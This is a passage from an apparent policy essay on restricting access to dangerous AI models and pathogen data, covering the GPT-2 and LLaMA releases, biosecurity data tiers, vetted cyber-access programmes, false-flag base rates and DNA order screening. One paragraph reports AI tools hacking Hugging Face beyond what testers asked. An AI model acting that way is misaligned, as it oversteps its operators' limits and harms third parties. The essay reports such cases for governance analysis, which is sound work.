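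The advisory board reconsidered revised versions in March. It supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the attempted restriction lasted about six months. It would have been incomplete anyway, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011 and reviewers had read the manuscripts.

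Microsoft researchers and their colleagues used AI to redesign harmful proteins, to test whether companies that make DNA to order would still recognise them. Their paper describes the weakness they found and the improvements to the screening software, but a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the sensitive data and code. In October 2025 *Science* accepted this arrangement, which is much like the one that failed in 2012.

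The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) sorts the restricted material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement for that tier, which includes a promise of confidentiality. Microsoft funded the long-term storage. The arrangement allows material to be released once it is no longer dangerous, and allows another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

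This was easier than the H5N1 case because the authors wanted the restriction and arranged it before publication, one non-profit could run it without an agreement between governments, and most readers could understand the main finding without the restricted files. But such a scheme still takes work to run. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes an unnamed organisation with very similar material that was planning its own tiers. The organisation expected to spend staff time checking every user and to pay lawyers to handle user agreements and export controls.

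The IBBIS scheme is about a year old, so it is too early to tell how long such a restriction lasts. Approved users receive copies, which they could leak. The researchers used openly available design tools, so a skilled outsider could probably repeat some of the work without applying for access.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

Model weights can leak, just as a data set can, but outsiders can also train a similar model themselves. OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million on 20 August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

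Others copied GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full weights. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained his own version, but he decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, of Brown University, published a model of the same size as the full GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI kept the full weights private for nearly nine months, but a public substitute appeared after just over six.

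OpenAI used the delay to study the risks. It gave four outside research groups access to the models under legal agreements and worked on ways to detect machine-written text. In November it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The precautions may have helped, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous.

Meta's restriction on LLaMA failed much faster. On 24 February 2023 the company announced this family of models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. It sent the weights to approved researchers, who had to agree not to use them commercially. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people had already downloaded them. Within two weeks of the leak, programmers were running the smallest version on laptops, and a Stanford team had spent less than $600 training it to follow instructions.

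LLaMA leaked much sooner than the membership formula for software embargoes would suggest. If each recipient had a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, the chance of a leak in the first week would have been only 18 per cent, even with 1,000 recipients. The risk per person was probably much higher, because many people wanted the weights and someone who leaked them anonymously had little to fear. Leaked weights also keep working, whereas a software flaw loses much of its value once users install the fix.

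### Serving a model to researchers

Shevlane's alternative is structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights and gives users the model's answers. OpenAI did this with GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which it opened to selected users through an API in June 2020. Shevlane thought the debate about AI publication had focused too much on which information to release. He preferred cloud services to restricted programs that users run themselves, because users can alter or copy those programs to escape the restrictions.

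A secure research environment applies much the same idea to data. Controls on data and on weights overlap when someone trains a model inside such an environment. The model may memorise some of the data and later reproduce it, so a researcher who exports the weights might also export patients' records. UK Biobank plans to investigate this risk. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees called biological AI tools a condensed form of the data used to train them. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore forbid researchers to export the weights of models trained on very hazardous data.

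When a provider offers a model through an API without releasing its weights, outside researchers cannot examine the weights and may be unable to repeat an old experiment after the provider changes or withdraws the model. Carter and Butchello reply that many biologists lack the computers or skills to run a published model, so an API can bring in more users than a download. Their argument is stronger for biologists who want a prediction than for computer scientists who want to know how the model produced it.

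Some companies offer both online access and downloadable weights. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, through an online service, and academics can apply to download the weights. EvolutionaryScale provides online access to its protein model ESM3 but lets academics download a smaller version.

### Five levels of pathogen data

Another approach is to restrict the data needed to train a dangerous model. Bloomfield and colleagues cite early evidence that this could work for biology. ESM3 did worse on tests about viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and it made poor predictions about human viruses. But its predictions improved when some of Bloomfield's team trained it further on viruses that infect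 people. Leaving data out of an open-weight model is therefore a weak safeguard if anyone can get the data and train the model on it.

They propose sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Condition for access | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
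| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Logs of use; limits on download speed |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive outside them or escape detection | Accredited identity | Physical security keys; hidden marks that help to trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use | Secure research environment; decoy data that reveals intruders |
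| BDL-4 | How variants of possible pandemic viruses become more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance | Secure research environment; facial recognition |

Detailed data from experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's on H5N1 would probably fall into BDL-4. The levels would give researchers somewhere to put such data before publication, which Fouchier and Kawaoka did not have.

The rules would cover only new data, since existing data is already public. An independent Pathogen Data Board would set them for privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting data, and a committee would review each classification by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. These protections respond to the complaints about NIH's committees. The restrictions would lift for a pathogen causing a major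 outbreak, when laboratories need to share data quickly.

Bloomfield and colleagues admit that the levels rest on an uncertain assumption. They restrict laboratory results about what a virus does more tightly than its genetic sequence, because they expect those results to be more useful to a dangerous model. Some existing models can predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If future models can learn the most dangerous properties this way, people could train them on sequences that are already public, and the higher levels would protect much less.

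The definitions also need to be more precise. The paper criticises American research rules for asking scientists what they can "reasonably anticipate", a phrase people interpret differently, but its own levels use the same test. It leaves the board to turn the levels into lists of specific virus families and types of data. Other countries would need similar rules, or researchers could collect and publish the data there.

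### Access to biological AI tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published Carter and Butchello's framework for finished AI models. The framework assigns each tool one of four risk levels and sets lighter requirements for people who use the tool through an API than for those who want the full model.

| Risk level | Who can get the full model | Who can use it through an API |
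|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

To check that a user is legitimate, the developer verifies an email address or phone number and a connection to a relevant institution or group. If users also need a reason for access, the developer might ask for a video call or government identification, and for evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications. If access is for a specific project, the developer also looks at funding documents or contacts a colleague who knows the plans.

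A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact would be at level 1. A model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens, and tested against new laboratory results on their variants, would be at level 4. Ideally biosecurity experts would help assign the levels, but many developers have no access to them and would have to judge for themselves. A developer who wants a tool to be widely used has a reason to choose a low level.

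Scientists expect to be able to check and build on one another's work, and most journals and many funders require authors to release their data and tools. Some of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed had negotiated with journals over what they could withhold. The framework tries to reduce this conflict between openness and restriction by accepting peer review and replication as good reasons for access. This helps approved reviewers, but it doesn't help people without access find mistakes.

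Identity checks can also favour well-known universities over newer or poorer institutions, particularly in the global South. One interviewee wanted a person, rather than an automated system, to judge what applicants submit. Another warned that some scientists might hesitate to identify themselves, fearing that their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. Foreign researchers might also distrust a platform run by the US government.

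The framework's main weakness is that some users can receive the full model even at level 4. Carter and Butchello would make them sign a licence that forbids sharing, but Meta's restrictions on LLaMA did not stop the leak. Carter and Butchello also suggest letting users work with the weights on a protected system that prevents downloads. This is probably safer, provided someone pays for the output checks that UK Biobank lacked.

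## Vetted access to the strongest cyber and biology models

Anthropic and OpenAI don't share the weights of their strongest models, even with customers they trust. Approved customers send requests to the company's computers like everyone else, but the filters block less of what they ask. A dishonest customer can misuse the answers but has no copy of the model to post online, as someone did with LLaMA. Both companies check customers before granting access and monitor at least some of what they do with it.

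### From 50 organisations to open applications

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, and said it had no plans to release the model to the public. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for unusually good security. The flaw let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. The model had also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

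Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead shared the model with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use. It expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to repair what they could first. This is close to what Toner means by using an adaptation buffer.

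By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, among them suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software could cause a catastrophe. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

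Even so, the project was too small to reach the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic thought would probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It was not ready to open Mythos to everyone because it did not yet have filters that were strong and precise enough.

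In August Anthropic gave business customers a way to have Claude Mythos 5 scan their code without direct access to the model, through a product called Claude Security. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from users who can talk to the model directly and steer it towards harm. Claude Security customers receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. A list of flaws would also be useful to an attacker, so this arrangement depends on customers scanning only their own code.

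On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted security teams looser filters on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Security teams could now apply for Mythos without waiting for an invitation. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times as large. Repairs have lagged far behind, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports only 217 confirmed after seven months.

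### A hospital applies

Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples applies to the Cyber Verification Program in November 2026. It needs a paid Claude account. One of its administrators applies for the whole organisation, from the account that the security team will use.

The administrator gives the hospital's legal name, address and registration number, and describes what the security team does. Anthropic also checks the administrator's identity. It asks for a physical passport, driving licence or similar card, does not accept photocopies, and may ask for a live selfie.

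The hospital then chooses one of three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorised attempts to break in; writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems; research into the most severe techniques |
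| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos models and share some prohibitions, such as those on mass destruction of data, attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, and interference in elections.

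The hospital's analyst wants a working exploit for a publicly known flaw. Defense Access, the lower tier, covers "vulnerability triage and validation", which might include writing one. But exploit development belongs to Red Team Access, which Anthropic intends for testing firms and for in-house teams whose main work is attacking systems with permission. An analyst who spends most of the week answering security alerts probably would not qualify. The hospital can still use Defense Access to find out whether the flaw is real and how serious it is.

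If the hospital does have a team of testers, it must provide much more evidence. It must name the team and its leader, give the team's approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show that it runs a serious security programme, either with a current certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international security standard, or with proof that for at least a year it has paid outsiders for finding flaws. The testers' competence must be shown through professional certificates, published research or a test report with the sensitive parts removed. As an operator of critical infrastructure, the hospital would also need to be listed in the register for its sector.

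A hospital without such a team can hire a testing firm, which has to submit its own application. An established firm can qualify with one piece of evidence, such as recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can document a recent job. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

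Applicants must also formally declare that they have certain security protections in place. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity as well as a password. Red Team Access requires a phishing-resistant form, so a fake login page can't capture the second proof. It also requires company-controlled devices, limits on the outside computers those devices can contact, and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds a single managed login for all users and malware protection on their devices.

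Anthropic is less clear about API keys, the secret codes that let software use a model without a person logging in. One passage of its rules requires Red Team applicants to replace their keys at least every seven days, while another requires them to turn keys off altogether. The rules for Defense Access are clearer. Keys must expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 the tier will not allow them at all.

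Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access in depth. Applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running critical infrastructure is not enough by itself, and Anthropic thinks most infrastructure operators need only Defense Access. Glasswing members move into the top tier anyway.

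### After approval

After an organisation is approved, an administrator usually has to turn on access for particular staff. For the two higher tiers, the administrator can add only members of the team named in the application. On Anthropic's platform for software developers, every administrator also counts towards the user limit. If a hospital with 75 Red Team users adds one more, the whole organisation loses access on that platform until the number comes down. This gives managers a strong reason to remove people who have left.

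The hospital may use its access only on its own code, products and infrastructure, unless Anthropic separately approves work for others. The testing firm therefore needs this second approval, which takes about a week, before it can work for the hospital. The firm's staff may use Claude and give the hospital a finished report, but the hospital may not send prompts to the model or see its raw answers. Firms can also apply to build defensive products with similar limits. Anthropic does not yet allow products in which customers control the model, and it can remove members who serve customers without permission.

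Members normally have to let Anthropic store their requests and answers. An automated system flags possible misuse, which a person may then review. Organisations that Anthropic has already exempted from storage for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally without having their requests and answers stored (zero data retention).

A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and its rules include no appeal to an outside body. Anthropic's process is much quicker than that of the NIH committees that decide on access to genetic data, at least for Defense Access, but an applicant who disagrees with the company has little recourse.

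### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI built its equivalent in stages. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, verified defenders could use the general model GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, while a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model made for specialised work such as authorised break-ins. In August the company reorganised access into two tiers under Daybreak, its range of cybersecurity products. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, for most defenders. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, adds models trained specifically for security.

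Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the planned use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

The effect of each tier depends on the model, as of late November 2026:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
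|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

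Blue therefore doesn't benefit users of GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models. Anthropic offers more access at this level, since an individual researcher with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work.

Blue makes little difference to advanced requests, even on a model it covers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested its models on tasks such as getting past a login system, GPT-5.6 Cyber responded to 95 per cent of requests. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5 per cent with its standard safeguards and 2 per cent through Blue, so a user who wants help with an attack gains almost nothing from the lower tier. These are mostly tasks that OpenAI reserves for Red, so Blue may still be useful for reviewing code or investigating a break-in.

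GPT-6 Cyber appeared on 5 November 2026. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), the model succeeded on 48.5 per cent of tasks in ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw, compared with 32.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI rates its cyber ability as "Critical", a step above the older model's rating. The company first offered the model to a few approved customers and planned to admit the other Red organisations later.

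Like Anthropic, OpenAI leaves the looser safeguards off until an administrator turns them on. In its Codex programming tool, users who log in through ChatGPT must then also switch them on before making a request. This should reduce accidents, because ordinary coding tasks keep their normal protections. OpenAI also checks a GPT-6 Cyber customer's security set-up, and accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key would be of little use on another network.

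Members may not resell Daybreak access or build it into products for their customers. Approved companies are an exception and can use the models in their own security products and services, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. This protects more people, but OpenAI depends partly on these companies to control the end users.

### Access for life scientists

Approval for security work doesn't loosen the biology filters. If a hospital's security team had Red Team Access, Claude's answers on virology would still be restricted, and the hospital would have to apply separately for its virologists.

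Anthropic introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program with Mythos 5.1, as Liu notes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Approved biologists get the same model as the public, with fewer questions blocked. Mythos 5.2 is also available to vetted life sciences organisations. Through this vetted access, Anthropic has begun to open the topics that remained blocked after it retrained Fable 5's biology filter.

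OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. They apply through their OpenAI representative, and the company considers their biosafety, computer security and intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the models still refuse to help with weapons or other acute dangers. BioTIER similarly separates questions that can be answered for verified researchers from those that should be answered for almost nobody.

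In its public description, OpenAI doesn't list the documents an institution must supply or say how long a decision takes. So an institution can't easily judge its chances before applying, and outsiders can't judge whether the company treats applicants consistently. The greater caution in biology is understandable because no quick patch can undo a leak.

In *Know Your Scientist*, Jonathan Feldman and colleagues (2026) propose a more open system that borrows from the know-your-customer checks banks use against money laundering. They argue that filters work badly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do, and a new threat may not resemble any known one. They would therefore focus more on the user.

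Under this scheme, a university or research institute would vouch for its scientists and take responsibility for vetting them. The provider would compare the biological designs its tools produce with known dangerous sequences and watch for behaviour that doesn't fit the declared research. For example, a scientist approved to design enzymes for laundry detergent might prompt an inquiry by suddenly asking about proteins that help a virus enter human cells.

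The proposal could start without a new law, because universities already know their staff and run biosafety committees. But a university wants its scientists to have the best tools, so it might grant access too readily if nobody checks its decisions. Scientists without an institution would need some other sponsor. Unusual behaviour is also common in honest research, since scientists often change direction when an experiment surprises them.

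### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Vetting customers did not keep Mythos Preview within the chosen group for even a day. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using it since its announcement, through an Anthropic contractor's computing environment. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor, and said it had found no evidence that the access had affected its own systems.

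The users reportedly liked to try out unreleased models and had avoided using this one for cybersecurity. That account came from someone connected with the group, who had an obvious reason to make its members sound harmless. If the account is accurate, the breach did little damage because the users held back, and Anthropic could not have counted on that.

The incident showed that checks on applicants do not cover everyone with access to a model. The provider's employees, contractors and cloud suppliers also handle it, and none of them apply to a customer programme. Stricter rules for a hospital's laptops would not have stopped people who got in through a contractor. The provider has to apply comparable controls to everyone who handles the model, including those who only help to test it.

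### What vetting can establish

Documents can show who applicants are, where they work and what security work they have done, but not what they will want in a year. A tester who passes every check may fall into debt a few months later and sell an exploit, or may leave a laptop unlocked on a train.

Anthropic's requirements address different failures, and each leaves some risk:

| Possible failure | Requirement that helps | Remaining risk |
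|---|---|---|
| Someone invents a person or a company | Photo identification, a live selfie and business registration | A real company that criminals control |
| A real company has no genuine security work | Certificates, credits for finding flaws and past test reports | A skilled team that also works for criminals |
| A thief steals a password | Phishing-resistant login and company-controlled devices | A thief who takes over an approved device |
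| A thief steals an API key | Keys that expire within seven days, or a ban on keys | Up to a week of misuse, where keys are allowed |
| An approved employee turns dishonest | Background checks, limits on users and stored records | An employee with a clean past who works slowly |
| A member resells access | Separate approval for each service offered to customers | Sales that Anthropic does not notice |

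Several of these protections depend on the applicant's honesty. Anthropic's platform can automatically check whether API keys expire on time, but it is much harder for the company to verify that an employer carried out background checks. Anthropic can expel a customer for a false declaration, but usually only after something else has revealed the lie.

Limits on the number of users reduce the chance that one of them will misuse the access. If each user has a 1 per cent chance of misusing it in a year, the membership formula for shared software flaws gives a 53 per cent chance of at least one case among 75 users and a 22 per cent chance among 25. But the limits apply to each organisation separately, so the roughly 200 organisations from Glasswing could together have 5,000 users in the top tier.

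An honest tester might also attack the wrong system. Anthropic requires in-house teams to get permission for each test, but a model usually can't determine from a network address whether the owner has agreed. Stored records can help investigators work out what happened, but they may not prevent the first intrusion.

The model itself might go beyond what the tester asked for. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI was still investigating how its AI tools had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Checking the user's identity does not protect against this. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* therefore describes the newer model as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. That training matters more in a trusted-access programme, where the provider has removed some of the filters that might otherwise stop the model.

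### The case for favouring defenders

In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, argue that providers should give defenders better access than attackers, an approach they call differential access. Refusing dangerous requests isn't enough to achieve this, because it may leave defenders no better equipped.

They describe three approaches for different levels of risk. For the least dangerous tools, a provider should promote access and encourage defenders to adopt them. For riskier tools, it should manage access, setting different conditions for different groups. For the most dangerous, it should deny access by default and admit only a few trusted defenders, while still looking for ways to help defenders without access.

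The companies now do roughly all of this. Anthropic promotes free scans for open source software, manages access through its Defense and Red Team tiers, and reserves Specialized Access for a few organisations. Its August arrangement, in which customers receive repairs but not exploits, also follows the advice to help defenders who can't use the most powerful model directly.

Differential access works only if defenders make better use of their head start than attackers make of whatever reaches them. Large technology companies can assign hundreds of engineers to repairs, but a small water company may have nobody who can install a fix without interrupting the supply. An engineer or a tested replacement part might help that company more than a place in the programme.

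### Choosing winners among defenders

Vetting also gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also need access to the best models. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which all sell security products, were among the first Glasswing partners. A smaller competitor may have had to wait six months before it could apply for access to Mythos.

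Anthropic can reply that it had to start somewhere, and that a flaw in a widely used product endangers far more people than one in an obscure product. Its June criterion, the number of people an attack could affect, is a reasonable way to choose where to start, but it inevitably favours companies that are already large. OpenAI's interest in how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly may favour them too.

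The October rules are fairer than invitations, because any company can read what evidence Anthropic wants. A small testing firm also has its own route into the Red Team tier. Two major providers run programmes, so a firm rejected by one can try the other. But this competition is less reassuring for safety, because a provider that earns money from each member has a reason to admit too many. Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* notes that wider access could support Anthropic's growth as it and OpenAI race to go public.

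Nobody has yet shown how much early access helped the chosen companies commercially. Researchers could compare their products and sales with those of similar firms that got access later. Without such evidence, the complaint is plausible but hard to weigh against the benefit of repairing important software first.

### Individuals and small laboratories

Independent researchers find many of the flaws that large companies miss, but Anthropic and OpenAI limit these researchers to the lowest tier. They may need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is dangerous, and neither company lets individuals apply for the tier meant for that work. OpenAI says a few individuals may have higher access as an exception, but it isn't accepting applications for that access.

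The companies have reason to set this limit, because an organisation has colleagues who might notice misuse, managers who control the accounts, and more to lose if the provider expels it. Even an honest researcher working alone can offer none of these safeguards. A professional body that knew its members well might be able to vouch for them, much as universities would vouch for scientists under Feldman and colleagues' scheme.

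Price can also exclude people. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview, after the free credits, at $25 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 and $100 for the same amounts. A long search through a large program can use many millions of tokens.

Both companies subsidise access for some who might otherwise go without it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and the company's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* lists "democratizing" defence first. In August, Anthropic promised $35 million in credits to organisations that repair open source software. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) also began offering open source projects free regular scans by its strongest models and sending engineers to help those who protect power grids, water systems and transport.

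These offers answer the objection better for people who need secure software than for people who do security research. A volunteer who maintains a program can benefit from a free scan without access to the model. But a researcher who receives only a list of flaws can't explore a new type of attack or check whether the model has overlooked something. The scans may also give volunteers more work, because someone still has to check each report and write a safe fix.

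The problem is probably worse in biology. OpenAI's programme excludes laboratories without a service agreement, however good their biosafety is. A small laboratory in a poorer country may have its own government's approval to handle a dangerous pathogen but no relationship with an American AI company. Carter and Butchello's interviewees raised a similar concern about identity checks. Letting laboratories apply directly under published criteria would reduce the disadvantage without loosening the safety requirements.

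### Surveillance of security work

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) observes that security teams have to accept closer monitoring in return for weaker filters. Their conversations with a model can be very sensitive. A hospital's tester might upload a plan of its network, a list of unpatched servers and code to break into them. A provider that stores such material for many customers becomes an attractive target. An intrusion like the one on the vendor-sec mailing list might reveal weaknesses in hospitals, banks and power stations at once.

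The customers' clients may also object. A testing firm often promises to keep what it finds confidential, and its client may not want a copy on an American company's servers. Even if no one steals the records, the provider learns which organisations are vulnerable and what they are working on. Some customers compete with the provider or with its business partners.

However, a provider that deletes each request immediately can't recognise a suspicious pattern across many of them. Storage matters more for approved members than for the public, because the filters block fewer of their requests.

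Providers can protect customers without giving up all monitoring. Anthropic is developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible organisations will store the data on cloud systems they control. OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not automatically include zero data retention, and a customer that uses GPT-6 Cyber without data retention must set up Private Safety Processing. These arrangements should reduce the amount of material held in one place, but their value depends on who can open the records and under what conditions.

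Customers also need to know the provider's rules for handling data before they upload anything. The provider could state how long it keeps each type of data, which employees can read it and whether it uses any of it for training or product research. An outside auditor could then check that the provider follows these rules, so that security teams don't have to rely on its word alone.

### Private companies and one government as gatekeepers

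The US government takes part in reviewing applicants for Specialized Access, and may also have to approve them. It can contribute information that Anthropic lacks, such as which companies secretly work for a foreign intelligence service. It also has a legitimate interest in knowing who is learning to attack power grids and payment systems.

The arrangement is less comfortable for foreign organisations. A European electricity company that wants to test its own network with the best model must describe sensitive work to an American company, which will discuss the application with officials from the US government, which runs its own hacking operations. The electricity company might reasonably decide to do without the model, and its network would be less secure.

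The US government showed with its June 2026 export controls that it can cut off foreign users. Glasswing's expansion earlier that month had included organisations in more than 15 countries, so some of those defenders probably lost access to a tool they had just begun to use.

The problem would remain if Anthropic and OpenAI alone made the decision, since neither company answers to the public as an elected government does. An independent organisation could set common criteria, hear appeals and include experts from several countries. Anthropic suggested in April that, in the medium term, an independent body might be the ideal home for large security projects of this kind. Such a body would still need the companies to share their models and governments to share intelligence, and either could refuse.

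## Flagging suspicious requests in DNA synthesis, banking and online platforms

Vetting can't show what an approved customer will ask for later, so a provider also has to monitor requests. DNA synthesis companies, banks and online platforms have done this for years. They flag orders, payments and files that look dangerous, and most of these alerts turn out to be false or lead nowhere.

### Why most flags are wrong

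Suppose an AI provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 99 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 99 malicious requests and 99,999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take more than 8,000 hours, about a year's work for four or five people.

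The filter makes few mistakes, but harmless requests are so common that 1 per cent of them far outnumber the malicious ones. Let a be the share of all requests that are malicious, called the base rate. Let c be the share of malicious requests that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then

ac ÷ (ac + (1 − a)f)

Here, a is 0.00001, so raising c from 99 to 100 per cent changes almost nothing. The provider gains much more by reducing f or by looking at a group of requests in which a is higher.

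A second check reduces f. If an equally accurate reviewer examines every flag and makes mistakes independently of the filter, about 98 malicious and 1,000 harmless requests remain flagged. Using user history can raise the value of a. If 5,000 of the requests come from accounts with confirmed violations, and 50 of those requests are malicious, about half of the original filter's flags on these accounts are correct.

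| Method | Flags | Correct flags | Share that are right | Malicious requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 100,098 | 99 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Filter and independent second check | 1,098 | 98 | 1 in 11 | 2 |
| Filter, only on accounts with past violations | 99 | about 50 | 1 in 2 | about 50 |

The second check helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Two filters that both flag virus names will stop many of the same honest virologists. If the second filter repeats half of the first one's false flags, about 50,000 harmless requests remain flagged. New customers have no history to check, and in this example half of the malicious requests come from accounts with clean records.

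### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often order DNA instead of making it themselves. Short pieces can arrive within a day in many parts of the world and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) by EBRC, an American research consortium. Because someone could use such DNA to make a pathogen or a toxin, an industry group called the International Gene Synthesis Consortium introduced checks on customers and orders in 2009. The US health department recommended similar checks the following year.

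Suppose the hospital's virologist orders part of a flu gene to develop a diagnostic test. The DNA company's software compares the order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and flags a close match. People who develop tests and vaccines also need such sequences, so the match isn't evidence of bad intent. An employee therefore checks what the sequence does and who ordered it, and may ask for proof that the hospital has approved the work as safe. The company then decides whether to ship.

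DNA synthesis companies screen orders differently. Most built their own systems, and the commercial tools that some now use differ in their algorithms and databases, as *Progress Prospects on a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* explains. One company may therefore flag an order that another does not.

With the FBI's approval, a team led by MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt tested DNA synthesis companies' screening in October 2023. The team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. Esvelt told a US Senate committee that the buyer had used a pseudonym, had no ties to flu research and had falsely claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments (Esvelt, 2024, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*).

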